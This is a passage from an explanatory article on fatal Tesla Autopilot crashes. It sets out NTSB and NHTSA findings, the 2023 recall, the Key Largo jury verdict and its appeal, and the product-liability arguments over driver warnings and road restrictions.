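The NTSB lets manufacturers take part in an investigation as "parties". They supply technical experts and agree not to publish information about the crash without the agency's approval. Tesla signed such an agreement and then made three public statements in two weeks.

Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) traces Tesla's public response. On 27 March, before it had recovered the logs, Tesla blamed the missing cushion for the severity of the crash. On 30 March it acknowledged that Autopilot had been on and published details about the warnings and the driver's hands. The NTSB said it was unhappy with the disclosure. On 10 April, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla stated that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that he had not been paying attention. *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash*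 (Korosec, 2018) prints the full statement, which does not mention that Autosteer had turned the car towards the barrier.

Tesla and the NTSB disagreed about who ended Tesla's role in the investigation. Tesla announced that it had withdrawn because it could not accept a ban of more than a year on releasing information. In a letter to Elon Musk, Sumwalt wrote that he had told Musk by telephone on 11 April that the agency had revoked Tesla's status, and he described Tesla's last statement as incomplete and speculative about the cause (NTSB, 2018). Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that the company withdrew to pre-empt its removal.

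The removal applied only to the Mountain View case. In the same letter, Sumwalt wrote that the NTSB looked forward to continuing its work with Tesla on the Culver City crash.

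## What did the federal investigators and the regulator conclude?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated four of the crashes, and in each it cited both the Tesla driver's inattention and some aspect of Autopilot's design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, examined the Williston crash and closed its inquiry in 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another inquiry in 2021, which led Tesla to recall two million cars.

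### The four probable causes

The NTSB distinguishes the probable cause of a crash from factors that contributed to it. The table sorts the wording of its four findings into these two categories.

| What the NTSB named | Williston | Culver City | Mountain View | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver's inattention or distraction, and overreliance on Autopilot | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
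| Truck driver's failure to yield | Cause | – | – | Cause |
| Autopilot's own steering ("system limitations") | – | – | Cause | – |
| Autopilot's design or monitoring, which let the driver disengage | Contributing | Cause | Contributing | Contributing |
| Use of Autopilot against Tesla's guidance or outside its intended conditions | Contributing | Cause | – | Contributing |
| NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking safeguards | – | – | – | Contributing |
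| California's highway agencies | – | – | Contributed to the injuries | – |

NTSB investigators included the car's own action in the probable cause of only one of the four crashes, Mountain View, where Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations" and the driver did not respond. In the other three, the car failed to brake for an obstacle, and the probable cause does not mention that failure, although the Williston report includes a separate finding that the system did not identify the truck. The board probably regarded poor detection as a known limit of Level 2 cars, which the driver is there to cover, whereas steering out of a lane towards a barrier is harder to describe that way.

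The NTSB also changed how it described misuse. In the Williston report, it said Autopilot's design had "permitted" the driver to use it in ways that Tesla warned against. In the Culver City report, it counted the driver's misuse as part of the cause because he had stopped watching the road, even though he was on a motorway, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. In the Delray Beach report, it was more direct about Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the roads and conditions it was intended for. In the same finding, it faulted NHTSA for never developing a method to verify that manufacturers had such limits in place.

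None of these findings establishes how much each party was to blame, and federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

### Should Autosteer work on roads with cross traffic?

The NTSB argued that the software should have kept Autosteer off wherever traffic could cross, instead of leaving the choice to the driver. Its reasons were that Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, that Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, and that the car could identify the type of road it was on.

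There is good evidence that the car could identify the type of road it was on. In its Williston report, the NTSB found that Tesla's software used satellite positioning, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs to determine the road type and speed limit, and capped the car's speed accordingly. On State Road 24, an undivided road that the software classed as "non-preferred", Joshua Brown could go no more than 5 mph over the limit on Autopilot. On US-27A, a "preferred" road, the cap was 90 mph. If the car could not detect a speed limit, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) would not cruise faster than 45 mph. Tesla therefore restricted Autopilot's speed based on the road, but did not restrict which roads drivers could use it on.

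However, Brown died on US-27A, which Tesla classified as "preferred" even though it had junctions and private driveways. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report on the regulator's first inquiry, records Tesla's position that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. The owner's manual described roads with entry and exit ramps, a much stricter test. Both Florida crashes happened on divided highways with cross traffic. A lockout would have prevented them only if it used the manual's definition, because one based on the divider would have left Autosteer available at both places.

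Christopher Hart, a board member, added a statement to the Williston report calling the manual's warning ambiguous, because US-27A "is arguably a highway". He also doubted that many owners would read it. Hart objected to the name "Autopilot" as well, writing that airline pilots know how much work an autopilot leaves them, but ordinary drivers may conclude from the word that they need not pay attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had told NHTSA in 2016 that automated systems should "self-enforce" their limits.

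In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other car makers add safeguards to limit the use of their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the car makers had done so.

NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter to the board's chairman, calling this task "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". The intended conditions include speed, weather, light and traffic as well as road type, and they differ between manufacturers and change with software updates. US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable, and NHTSA saw no single test that could cover every system and condition. If a car worked only on mapped roads, testers could not check its other functions on a closed track. The agency's main argument was that a Level 2 system relies on an attentive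 driver to manage these conditions.

The practical objections have some force against the recommendation as the NTSB worded it, since nobody can test every combination of weather, light and traffic. They are much weaker against a limit on road type alone. Tesla's cars already used a road map, and a tester could drive to a road with farm entrances and see whether Autosteer switched on. NHTSA's point about the driver is more fundamental, but it depends on drivers knowing the system's limits and staying within them, which the NTSB doubted they would do.

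A limit on road type would not have prevented the Culver City or Mountain View crashes, because both happened on motorways. After Mountain View, the board also called for better detection. *NTSB* (Willems, 2020), a news article on the findings, quotes the board's view that collision avoidance systems must "effectively detect potential hazards" for partial automation to be safe at high speed. The board made nine recommendations in that case and listed "Insufficient Federal Oversight of Partial Driving Automation Systems" among seven safety issues (CollisionWeek, 2020). The board asked NHTSA to extend its crash-avoidance ratings to roadside safety hardware and cross traffic. NHTSA replied that it had published draft test procedures for cross traffic and might add them to the ratings once the research was complete.

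In its Williston report, the NTSB also revived an older proposal for every vehicle to broadcast its position, speed and heading by radio, so that a car could receive a warning about a truck that its own cameras and radar had missed. The NTSB cited a simulation study in which such a system for junctions prevented 19% to 35% of straight crossing-path crashes, provided both vehicles had it. NHTSA had proposed a rule for such radios in January 2017 but left out heavy commercial vehicles, an omission the NTSB called a missed opportunity.

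### What a hand on the wheel can show

Even on a suitable road, a driver has to watch for what the car misses, and Autopilot checked this by measuring torque on the steering wheel. The NTSB called torque a "poor surrogate" for attention, because the weight of a hand is enough to register even when the driver isn't looking at the road. The board also cited research showing that people are bad at passively monitoring automation, a problem that telling drivers to try harder is unlikely to solve.

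The table gives the data from the four cars. The Mountain View row covers only the last stretch on Autopilot.

| Crash | Time on Autopilot | Hands detected | Final period without hands detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | 37 min | 25 s (1%) | Not stated |
| Culver City | 29 min | 78 s (4%) | 3 min 41 s |
| Mountain View | Almost 19 min | About 12 min (66%) | 6 s |
| Delray Beach | 9.9 s | At most 2.2 s | 7.7 s |

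During the trip, Brown's car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel, and six of them were followed by a chime. The car detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for an average of less than four seconds. He apparently touched the wheel when prompted and then let go. He never reached the second, louder chime, so he was complying with the car's rules.

The figures from Williston and Culver City mainly show how long the software let drivers keep their hands off the wheel. The Mountain View crash is better evidence against using steering-wheel torque to monitor drivers. Walter Huang's car detected his hands for about two-thirds of the last stretch, far more than in the other two long drives, and he still did nothing when the car left the lane.

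The NTSB compared the wait of one to five minutes before the first warning in Brown's car with a United Nations rule that was about to take effect in Europe. The rule would require a lane-keeping system to display a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch itself off in a controlled way after a minute.

The European rule would have changed the drives at Williston and Culver City considerably. But it would not have triggered a warning before the other two crashes, because neither driver's hands had been off the wheel for 15 seconds. Only a monitor that tracked the driver's gaze could have helped in those crashes, and it might not have helped at Delray Beach, where Autopilot had been fully on for less than ten seconds.

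The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had such a monitor, an infrared camera on the steering column that followed the driver's head position, and Toyota had put eye tracking in some Lexus cars. But the NTSB also named Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo models that, like Tesla's, relied on torque. It recommended that all six manufacturers of Level 2 cars find a more effective way to sense whether the driver was engaged.

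By August 2019 five of the six carmakers had replied to the recommendation, explaining their systems and what they were doing to keep drivers engaged. Tesla had not replied, according to the NTSB report on Culver City.

Tesla did respond publicly when that report appeared. In a statement quoted by Fortune, it described a monitoring system that "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and blocks Autopilot when they ignore the warnings. Consumer Reports quoted another passage, in which Tesla claimed that numerous updates had made its safeguards "smarter, safer, and more effective" on all its hardware.

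The lockout that Tesla added in September 2016 disabled Autosteer after three separate warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. If each chime counted as a warning, it would have locked Brown out well before his crash. The Culver City car had later software, but in its last 14 minutes it displayed four visual alerts and sounded one chime without locking the driver out. Because the lockout penalised drivers for being slow to touch the wheel, it did little about those who touched it promptly but looked elsewhere.

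Monitoring the driver with a camera does not fully solve the problem either. In March 2024, a Ford with a hands-free driving system hit a stopped vehicle in Philadelphia. The NTSB again listed the limitations of driver monitoring among the issues, along with the driver's alcohol impairment. In a summary of its recommendations, the board notes that no performance standards exist for driver monitoring or partial automation.

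### Why NHTSA found no defect in 2017

NHTSA opened its first inquiry, PE16-007, in June 2016 and closed it on 19 January 2017, eight months before the NTSB reported on Williston. The agency identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or automatic emergency braking (AEB), and no incident in which these systems "did not perform as designed".

The last phrase describes a standard that was easy to meet in this case, because Tesla had not designed AEB to brake for a truck crossing the road. A car that drove under the truck without braking had therefore performed as designed. NHTSA supported this view of AEB with its track tests and survey of other car makers.

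NHTSA also considered misuse by drivers. US courts had held that a car can be legally defective if it poses an unreasonable risk when owners misuse it in foreseeable ways, so the agency ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse the company had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's precautions appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety" from such misuse.

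Those precautions were mostly messages to drivers. Tesla explained the system's limits in the manual and in the notes to each software release. Drivers had to accept an agreement before they first used Autosteer, and a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel appeared each time they switched it on. NHTSA thought the information was "perhaps not as specific as it could be" but gave Tesla credit for providing it and for adding the new lockout.

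The crash data at the time also suggested that long periods of inattention were rare. Most of the other incidents developed in less than three seconds, and a General Motors study had found that most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, even when the car was steering. NHTSA described distractions of more than seven seconds, like the one that apparently preceded the Williston crash, as "uncommon, but foreseeable". It also reported that the cars' crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after they got Autosteer.

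Parts of the closing report suggest the opposite. Drawing on NHTSA's own research into partial automation, it advises designers to consider restricting a system on roads outside its intended environment. It later states that Autosteer worked on any type of road and that the driver was responsible for choosing where to use it. In a footnote, it acknowledges that drivers do not always read the manual and that manufacturers must therefore "design with the inattentive driver in mind". It treats the name Autopilot as outside the scope of the inquiry.

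NHTSA found no defect trend "at this time", but it stated that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

### How the same crash led to two conclusions

The NTSB and NHTSA hardly disagreed about what had happened at Williston. The NTSB accepted NHTSA's survey of the industry, then asked which factors had combined to cause the crash and which changes would make another less likely. A design can contribute to a crash even if it is normal for its industry.

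To decide whether there were grounds for a recall, NHTSA had to judge whether a defect in a whole population of cars posed an unreasonable risk. A single death in which the driver had ignored the manufacturer's instructions was weak evidence of that. The NTSB did not have to meet that standard because it can only make recommendations.

But the agencies also reached different judgements on the same safeguards. NHTSA regarded the September 2016 update as a further reason to close the case. The NTSB knew of the update but pointed out that drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever lane markings were adequate. The dispute continued after the Mountain View crash, when the board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, foreseeable misuse and use on unsuitable roads posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA replied in June 2020 that it had not determined that a defect investigation was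 warranted, and asked the board to close the recommendation. The Associated Press described the Delray Beach report as another case of "sparring" between the two agencies.

Neither agency could check the evidence entirely on its own. Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables from Brown's car, but only Tesla's own software could retrieve and interpret the data. The board recommended that cars record a standard set of data that investigators could read themselves, and that manufacturers regularly report crashes and the miles driven with automation switched on. In 2020 NHTSA was still studying what data the cars should record.

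### The second inquiry

On 13 August 2021, less than fourteen months after that letter, NHTSA opened a new investigation, PE21-020, because of eleven crashes at emergency scenes, including those in Culver City and Cloverdale. In 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, by which time the list had grown to sixteen crashes. NHTSA found that, on average, Autopilot had given up control of the car less than one second before the first impact, too late for an inattentive driver to do anything.

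The agency then widened its review to all types of crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators examined 446 of them in detail, using video, event recorders and data logs. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, though they also had video and logs for some. They excluded 489 of the 956 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, insufficient data or Autopilot not being fully on.

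The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 145, the car lost traction on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In 111, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by turning the wheel, perhaps without noticing, while TACC kept the car moving. In the largest group, 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

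For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 cases, or 54%, the driver had at least five seconds to react. That is usually enough to stop even from highway speed, since the estimate for Williston was 3.6 seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

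These figures help to explain why NHTSA changed its mind. In 2017 it had seen one long distraction, which it considered uncommon, and otherwise mostly crashes that developed within three or four seconds. Now it had dozens of crashes in which the driver had missed something in plain view for longer than that. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for engagement, as Brown had, but the warnings often failed to keep them watching. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one included crashes in which another vehicle hit the Tesla. The later one also consists only of crashes, so it can't show how often drivers on Autopilot noticed a hazard and braked in time.

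One of the cases closely resembled his. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in a crash that killed one person. The car was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

NHTSA also reached a different conclusion this time when it compared Tesla with other manufacturers. In 2017 it had asked whether Tesla's emergency braking was typical. It now looked at the combination of what each company's system could do and how it kept the driver involved, and found that Tesla was "an industry outlier". Autopilot worked in a wide range of conditions but had a weak system for checking on the driver. It also resisted when the driver tried to steer, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted.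 Other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from getting involved in the driving.

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it had declined to consider in 2017. It observed that other companies used words such as "assist" or "team", while "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much. In its closing summary, the agency described "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion about Brown's crash seven years earlier.

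### The recall and whether it worked

After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer sold in the United States, and Tesla fixed them by sending out a software update. Tesla's filing states that in certain circumstances the controls on Autosteer "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also repeats that the driver remains responsible for the car at all times.

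In its filing, Tesla thus reported weak controls on the driver as the defect. It did not report the cars' failure to detect trucks or fire engines as a defect, and it did not have to improve that detection. According to Teslarati, the remedy included additional checks when a driver used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to take responsibility. Drivers could therefore still use Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, a use the NTSB had wanted to rule out in 2017.

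NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened another inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the new software. The agency also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had meanwhile released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and the agency wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

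Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show that the remedy failed, since no one expected it to prevent every crash. NHTSA's tests are more informative. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes a letter in which the agency told Tesla it was "unable to identify a difference" between when the warnings began before the update and when they began after it. The testers had obscured the camera, presumably the one in the cabin that watches the driver. The result suggests that a driver who covered the camera, or whose camera had a poor view, would get warnings no sooner than before the recall, but it does not show how well the new software works when the view is clear.

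NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99%, had the remedy by January 2026, so slow installation is not the problem. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced an end to the query.

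## Whom did the courts hold responsible?

Only one of these crashes has led to a jury verdict against Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned the company 33% of the fault for the Key Largo crash and the driver 67%. Tesla settled with Walter Huang's family before a jury heard their case, and a Florida appeals court barred Jeremy Banner's estate from seeking punitive damages. California prosecuted the driver in the Gardena case.

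### Key Largo, 25 April 2019

George McGee drove 100 miles from Boca Raton to the Key Largo area two or three times a week. He bought a 2019 Model S early that year because he thought its driver-assistance package would help with the drive. Near its end, the route followed Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with little lighting. The road met another at a T-junction with a stop sign.

That night a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked on the shoulder by the junction. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. McGee's car ran the stop sign at about 62 mph and hit the side of the Tahoe, pushing it into them. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

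Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which decided what could go to trial, gives the fullest public account of the evidence. McGee had switched on Autopilot, and because the road was not a highway, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control limited the car to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator to go faster, while Autosteer kept steering. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the screen displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake.

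McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. "I dropped my phone. Oh my God," he told the emergency operator. He later agreed that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed.

The driver was pressing the accelerator, which raised the car's kinetic energy to about 90% above what it would have been at 45 mph and gave Tesla its main defence. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, but they disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the car's automatic braking.

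### What the car had detected

In the Williston crash, investigators found no record that the car had detected the truck. In the Key Largo crash, the recovered data and video showed that the software had detected the stop sign, the line painted at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It had also detected that the drivable road was about to end.

The car gave no forward collision warning and did not apply automatic emergency braking, although both systems could work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, but recorded no cause for the shutdown.

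According to one of the plaintiffs' experts, the video showed that the car detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. A car braking at 0.8 g from 62 mph stops in about 49 metres, so emergency braking at that moment could have prevented the crash. A warning alone would probably have come too late. If McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would have started braking only about 20 metres from the sign.

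In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said the car did nothing because the detections came from a "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to collect data for future features and could not brake or steer. The company said the functions that could brake were designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. It added that the software had correctly identified the Tahoe as outside the lane, and that braking for such objects would have caused more false alarms.

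That explanation is plausible, since carmakers limited emergency braking for the same reason in 2016. It also makes the Key Largo crash poor evidence that the cameras or radar missed an obstacle. The car detected the Tahoe, but Tesla had not designed it to brake for a vehicle in that position.

### A driver who kept losing Autopilot

The car's log contained evidence that was more awkward for Tesla. In three months, McGee ignored enough warnings to be locked out of Autopilot 23 times, roughly once per commute. He often responded to these lockouts, which Tesla called "strikeouts", by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again, which took him two and a half minutes on average.

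On the trip that ended in the crash, Autopilot had already locked the driver out once for ignoring its warnings (a "strikeout"), and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla's system had therefore recorded his repeated failure to do what the company required, but he could cancel the lockout by pulling over.

The monitor also failed in a different way in the last moments. According to Tesla, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the final 20 seconds, which Tesla presented as proof that he was in control. The plaintiffs argued that this proved a steering-wheel sensor could not detect whether a driver was watching the road, because McGee had one hand on the wheel while he was looking at the floor.

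### The trial

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla and settled separately with McGee (Fortune, 2025). Before the trial, Bloom dismissed their claims that Tesla had built this particular car badly and had negligently misrepresented what it could do. She let a jury decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it "as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the risk. Following industry standards counts in the maker's favour but is not conclusive.

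The plaintiffs relied mainly on two experts. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, analysed the car's log. Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, assessed the design more broadly. They identified three defects, and Tesla responded to each.

| Alleged defect | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road | Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, and the car could identify the type of road | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 restricted where drivers could use it, and that system was hands-free |
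| The car monitored the driver through the steering wheel | A camera would have shown that McGee was not watching the road | Only four cars had such cameras, and a camera might not have changed his behaviour |
| The car did not warn or brake | It had detected the obstacles | No car in 2019 could have avoided this crash, least of all with the driver pressing the accelerator |

Tesla's strongest response was on automatic emergency braking (AEB). It tested top-rated 2019 cars and found none that would have avoided the collision, and in its opening statement it challenged the plaintiffs to name one. Moore acknowledged before the trial that he had never said conclusively that AEB should have activated. He attributed its failure to activate partly to the Tahoe's orientation, the lighting and the car's speed.

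The plaintiffs had a better case that Tesla should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot. The car had capped its speed at 45 mph because of the type of road, so it had the information to refuse to run Autosteer there. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have limited Autopilot to the roads it was intended for. Other carmakers had not done so either, which is some evidence that the omission was reasonable. But most of the companies Tesla listed were not selling a system called Autopilot, and the NTSB had asked Tesla for this restriction in 2017.

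Causation was the weak point of the plaintiffs' case. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and they drop phones too. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have stayed off his phone in an ordinary car. But Moore argued that McGee would probably have paid more attention if he had been steering, because a driver who looks at the floor in an ordinary car soon risks drifting out of the lane. Bloom found this reasoning sound enough for a jury to hear.

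The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of covering up evidence in its handling of the crash data. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data, and that Bloom had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Three witnesses still testified solely about this issue. Bloom ruled that it had no bearing on punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

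The parties also disputed the use of Elon Musk's public statements as evidence. In September 2016 he had said of the planned radar braking that "it actually doesn't matter what the object is", giving a truck crossing the road as an example. Bloom allowed statements about Autopilot in general, because they could show what an ordinary buyer would expect, but ruled out predictions about fully self-driving cars. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had used such predictions anyway. McGee had not heard any of Musk's statements.

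### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found for the plaintiffs on 1 August 2025. Tesla owed its 33% share of the compensatory damages and all of the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on it alone. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the amounts in the right-hand column. The total for the estate is calculated from Tesla's share.

| Damages | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
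|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| All | About $329 million | About $243 million |

The plaintiffs' lawyers later revealed that Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, a figure Fortune (2025) reported from a court filing. After the verdict, Tesla's lawyers said the plaintiffs had blamed the car "when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility", according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*.

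At the end of August, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence had "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. In July several business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, filed a brief supporting Tesla (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (ifeng, 2026).

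Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap should be based on its own share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap were based on the jury's full compensatory award, it would be about $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award.

### The Banner case

The appeal also has to address a conflicting state court ruling, which favored Tesla. Banner's estate had sued Tesla over the Delray Beach crash, in which his car drove under a crossing trailer, and a trial judge allowed the estate to seek punitive damages. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court reversed that decision.

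In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), the court explained that punitive damages require negligence as serious as criminal manslaughter, a reckless disregard for human life. The court found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its Level 2 features were likely to kill or badly injure people. It called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and noted that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

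Banner used Autosteer on a highway with cross traffic. Before he could use it for the first time, he had to accept a warning that it was designed for highways with a centre divider, clean lane markings "and no cross-traffic".

The court added that it could not hold Tesla responsible for leaving out technology that the company had never advertised and nobody had yet developed. This is fair for braking for crossing trucks, which no carmaker surveyed by NHTSA had designed its cars to do by the 2016 model year. It is much less convincing for the estate's two other complaints, that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads and watched drivers with a camera, because Cadillac was already doing both in 2018.

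The ruling concerned only punitive damages. It did not decide whether the design was defective or whether Tesla owed the family compensation.

Tesla argues that the Banner ruling also rules out the $200 million award, because federal courts must apply Florida law as Florida's courts do. Before the trial, Bloom distinguished the two cases, writing that there appeared to be no evidence in Banner that Tesla knew of the dangers, that other makers had avoided them, or that Tesla could have fixed the defect. Tesla replied that Banner's estate had submitted such evidence.

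Tesla's conduct does not seem worse in the Key Largo case than in Banner's. Banner was not pressing the accelerator, and his crash closely repeated the one at Williston, which Tesla had known about for almost three years. The punitive damages therefore seem the part of the Key Largo verdict most likely to be overturned on appeal.

### Mountain View and Gardena

Huang's family sued Tesla over the Mountain View crash, in which Autosteer had turned the car towards a barrier. This was probably the strongest of these cases against Tesla, because the car itself had created the danger on the kind of road Tesla had designed Autosteer for. But Tesla had evidence that Huang might have been playing a game on his phone. The two sides settled for a confidential amount in April 2024, just before the trial was due to begin, so no court decided who was at fault.

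Fortune noted that settlements of this kind are normal for Tesla, as are dismissals. The few decided cases are therefore a poor guide to how strong the others were.

The Gardena crash led to a criminal case. On 29 December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway at high speed, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people in it. Autopilot did not stop for traffic lights at the time. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partly automated driving system, although the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation.

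The outcome was similar in Yokohama, where a court convicted the driver in the Tomei Expressway crash. But a criminal court decides only whether the driver broke the law, not how to divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer, so a conviction does not clear Tesla. In the civil case over the Key Largo crash, the jury could find McGee reckless and still hold Tesla partly responsible.

### Does a warning to watch the road protect the maker?

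In all these cases, Tesla had told drivers to watch the road. It also knew that its cars could not detect every obstacle and that some drivers would stop watching. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls this the old product liability question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof.

Tesla's best argument is that the driver knew the risk and could most easily have prevented the harm. McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to control the car and to stop at the sign, as he had done dozens of times before. Everyone knows it is dangerous to drive through a junction while looking at the floor, so he would have learned nothing from a further warning. He had not read the manual, so a clearer one could hardly have influenced him. Tesla also warned that almost any safety feature will encourage a few people to take more risks,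 and that if makers have to pay for the harm those people cause, they may hold back features that protect everyone else.

The plaintiffs' best argument is that a warning cannot replace a safer design when the maker can foresee that drivers will ignore it. Florida's test covers foreseeable use as well as intended use, and McGee's car had already recorded his misuse 23 times. Tesla prevented Autopilot from running with a door open, the seat belt undone or the headlights off, and it could have done the same on Card Sound Road. Moore also proposed suspending drivers from Autopilot for a week after a strikeout, a penalty that Tesla later adopted.

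McGee's testimony gave some support to both arguments. He understood that the car was not self-driving and would not stop for signs, but he expected it to stop for a parked car. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that this expectation was one reason Bloom did not treat him as solely responsible. She also thought that drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

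So far, warnings have helped Tesla in the Florida courts but have not fully protected it. They helped the company avoid punitive damages in the Banner case. In the Key Largo case, the jury awarded both compensatory and punitive damages against Tesla despite the warnings.

The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument about which roads Autopilot should have been allowed on, because a restriction would have been easy to implement, Tesla already had the data, and its own manual said where the system was meant to be used. Tesla is much harder to fault for Autopilot's failure to brake when no other car of the time would have braked. A foreseeable failure to detect an obstacle is not in itself a defect if nobody knows how to prevent it. But the more a company knows about such failures, the weaker its excuse for letting people use the system where the failures are likely to cause harm.

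### What the verdict establishes about the technology

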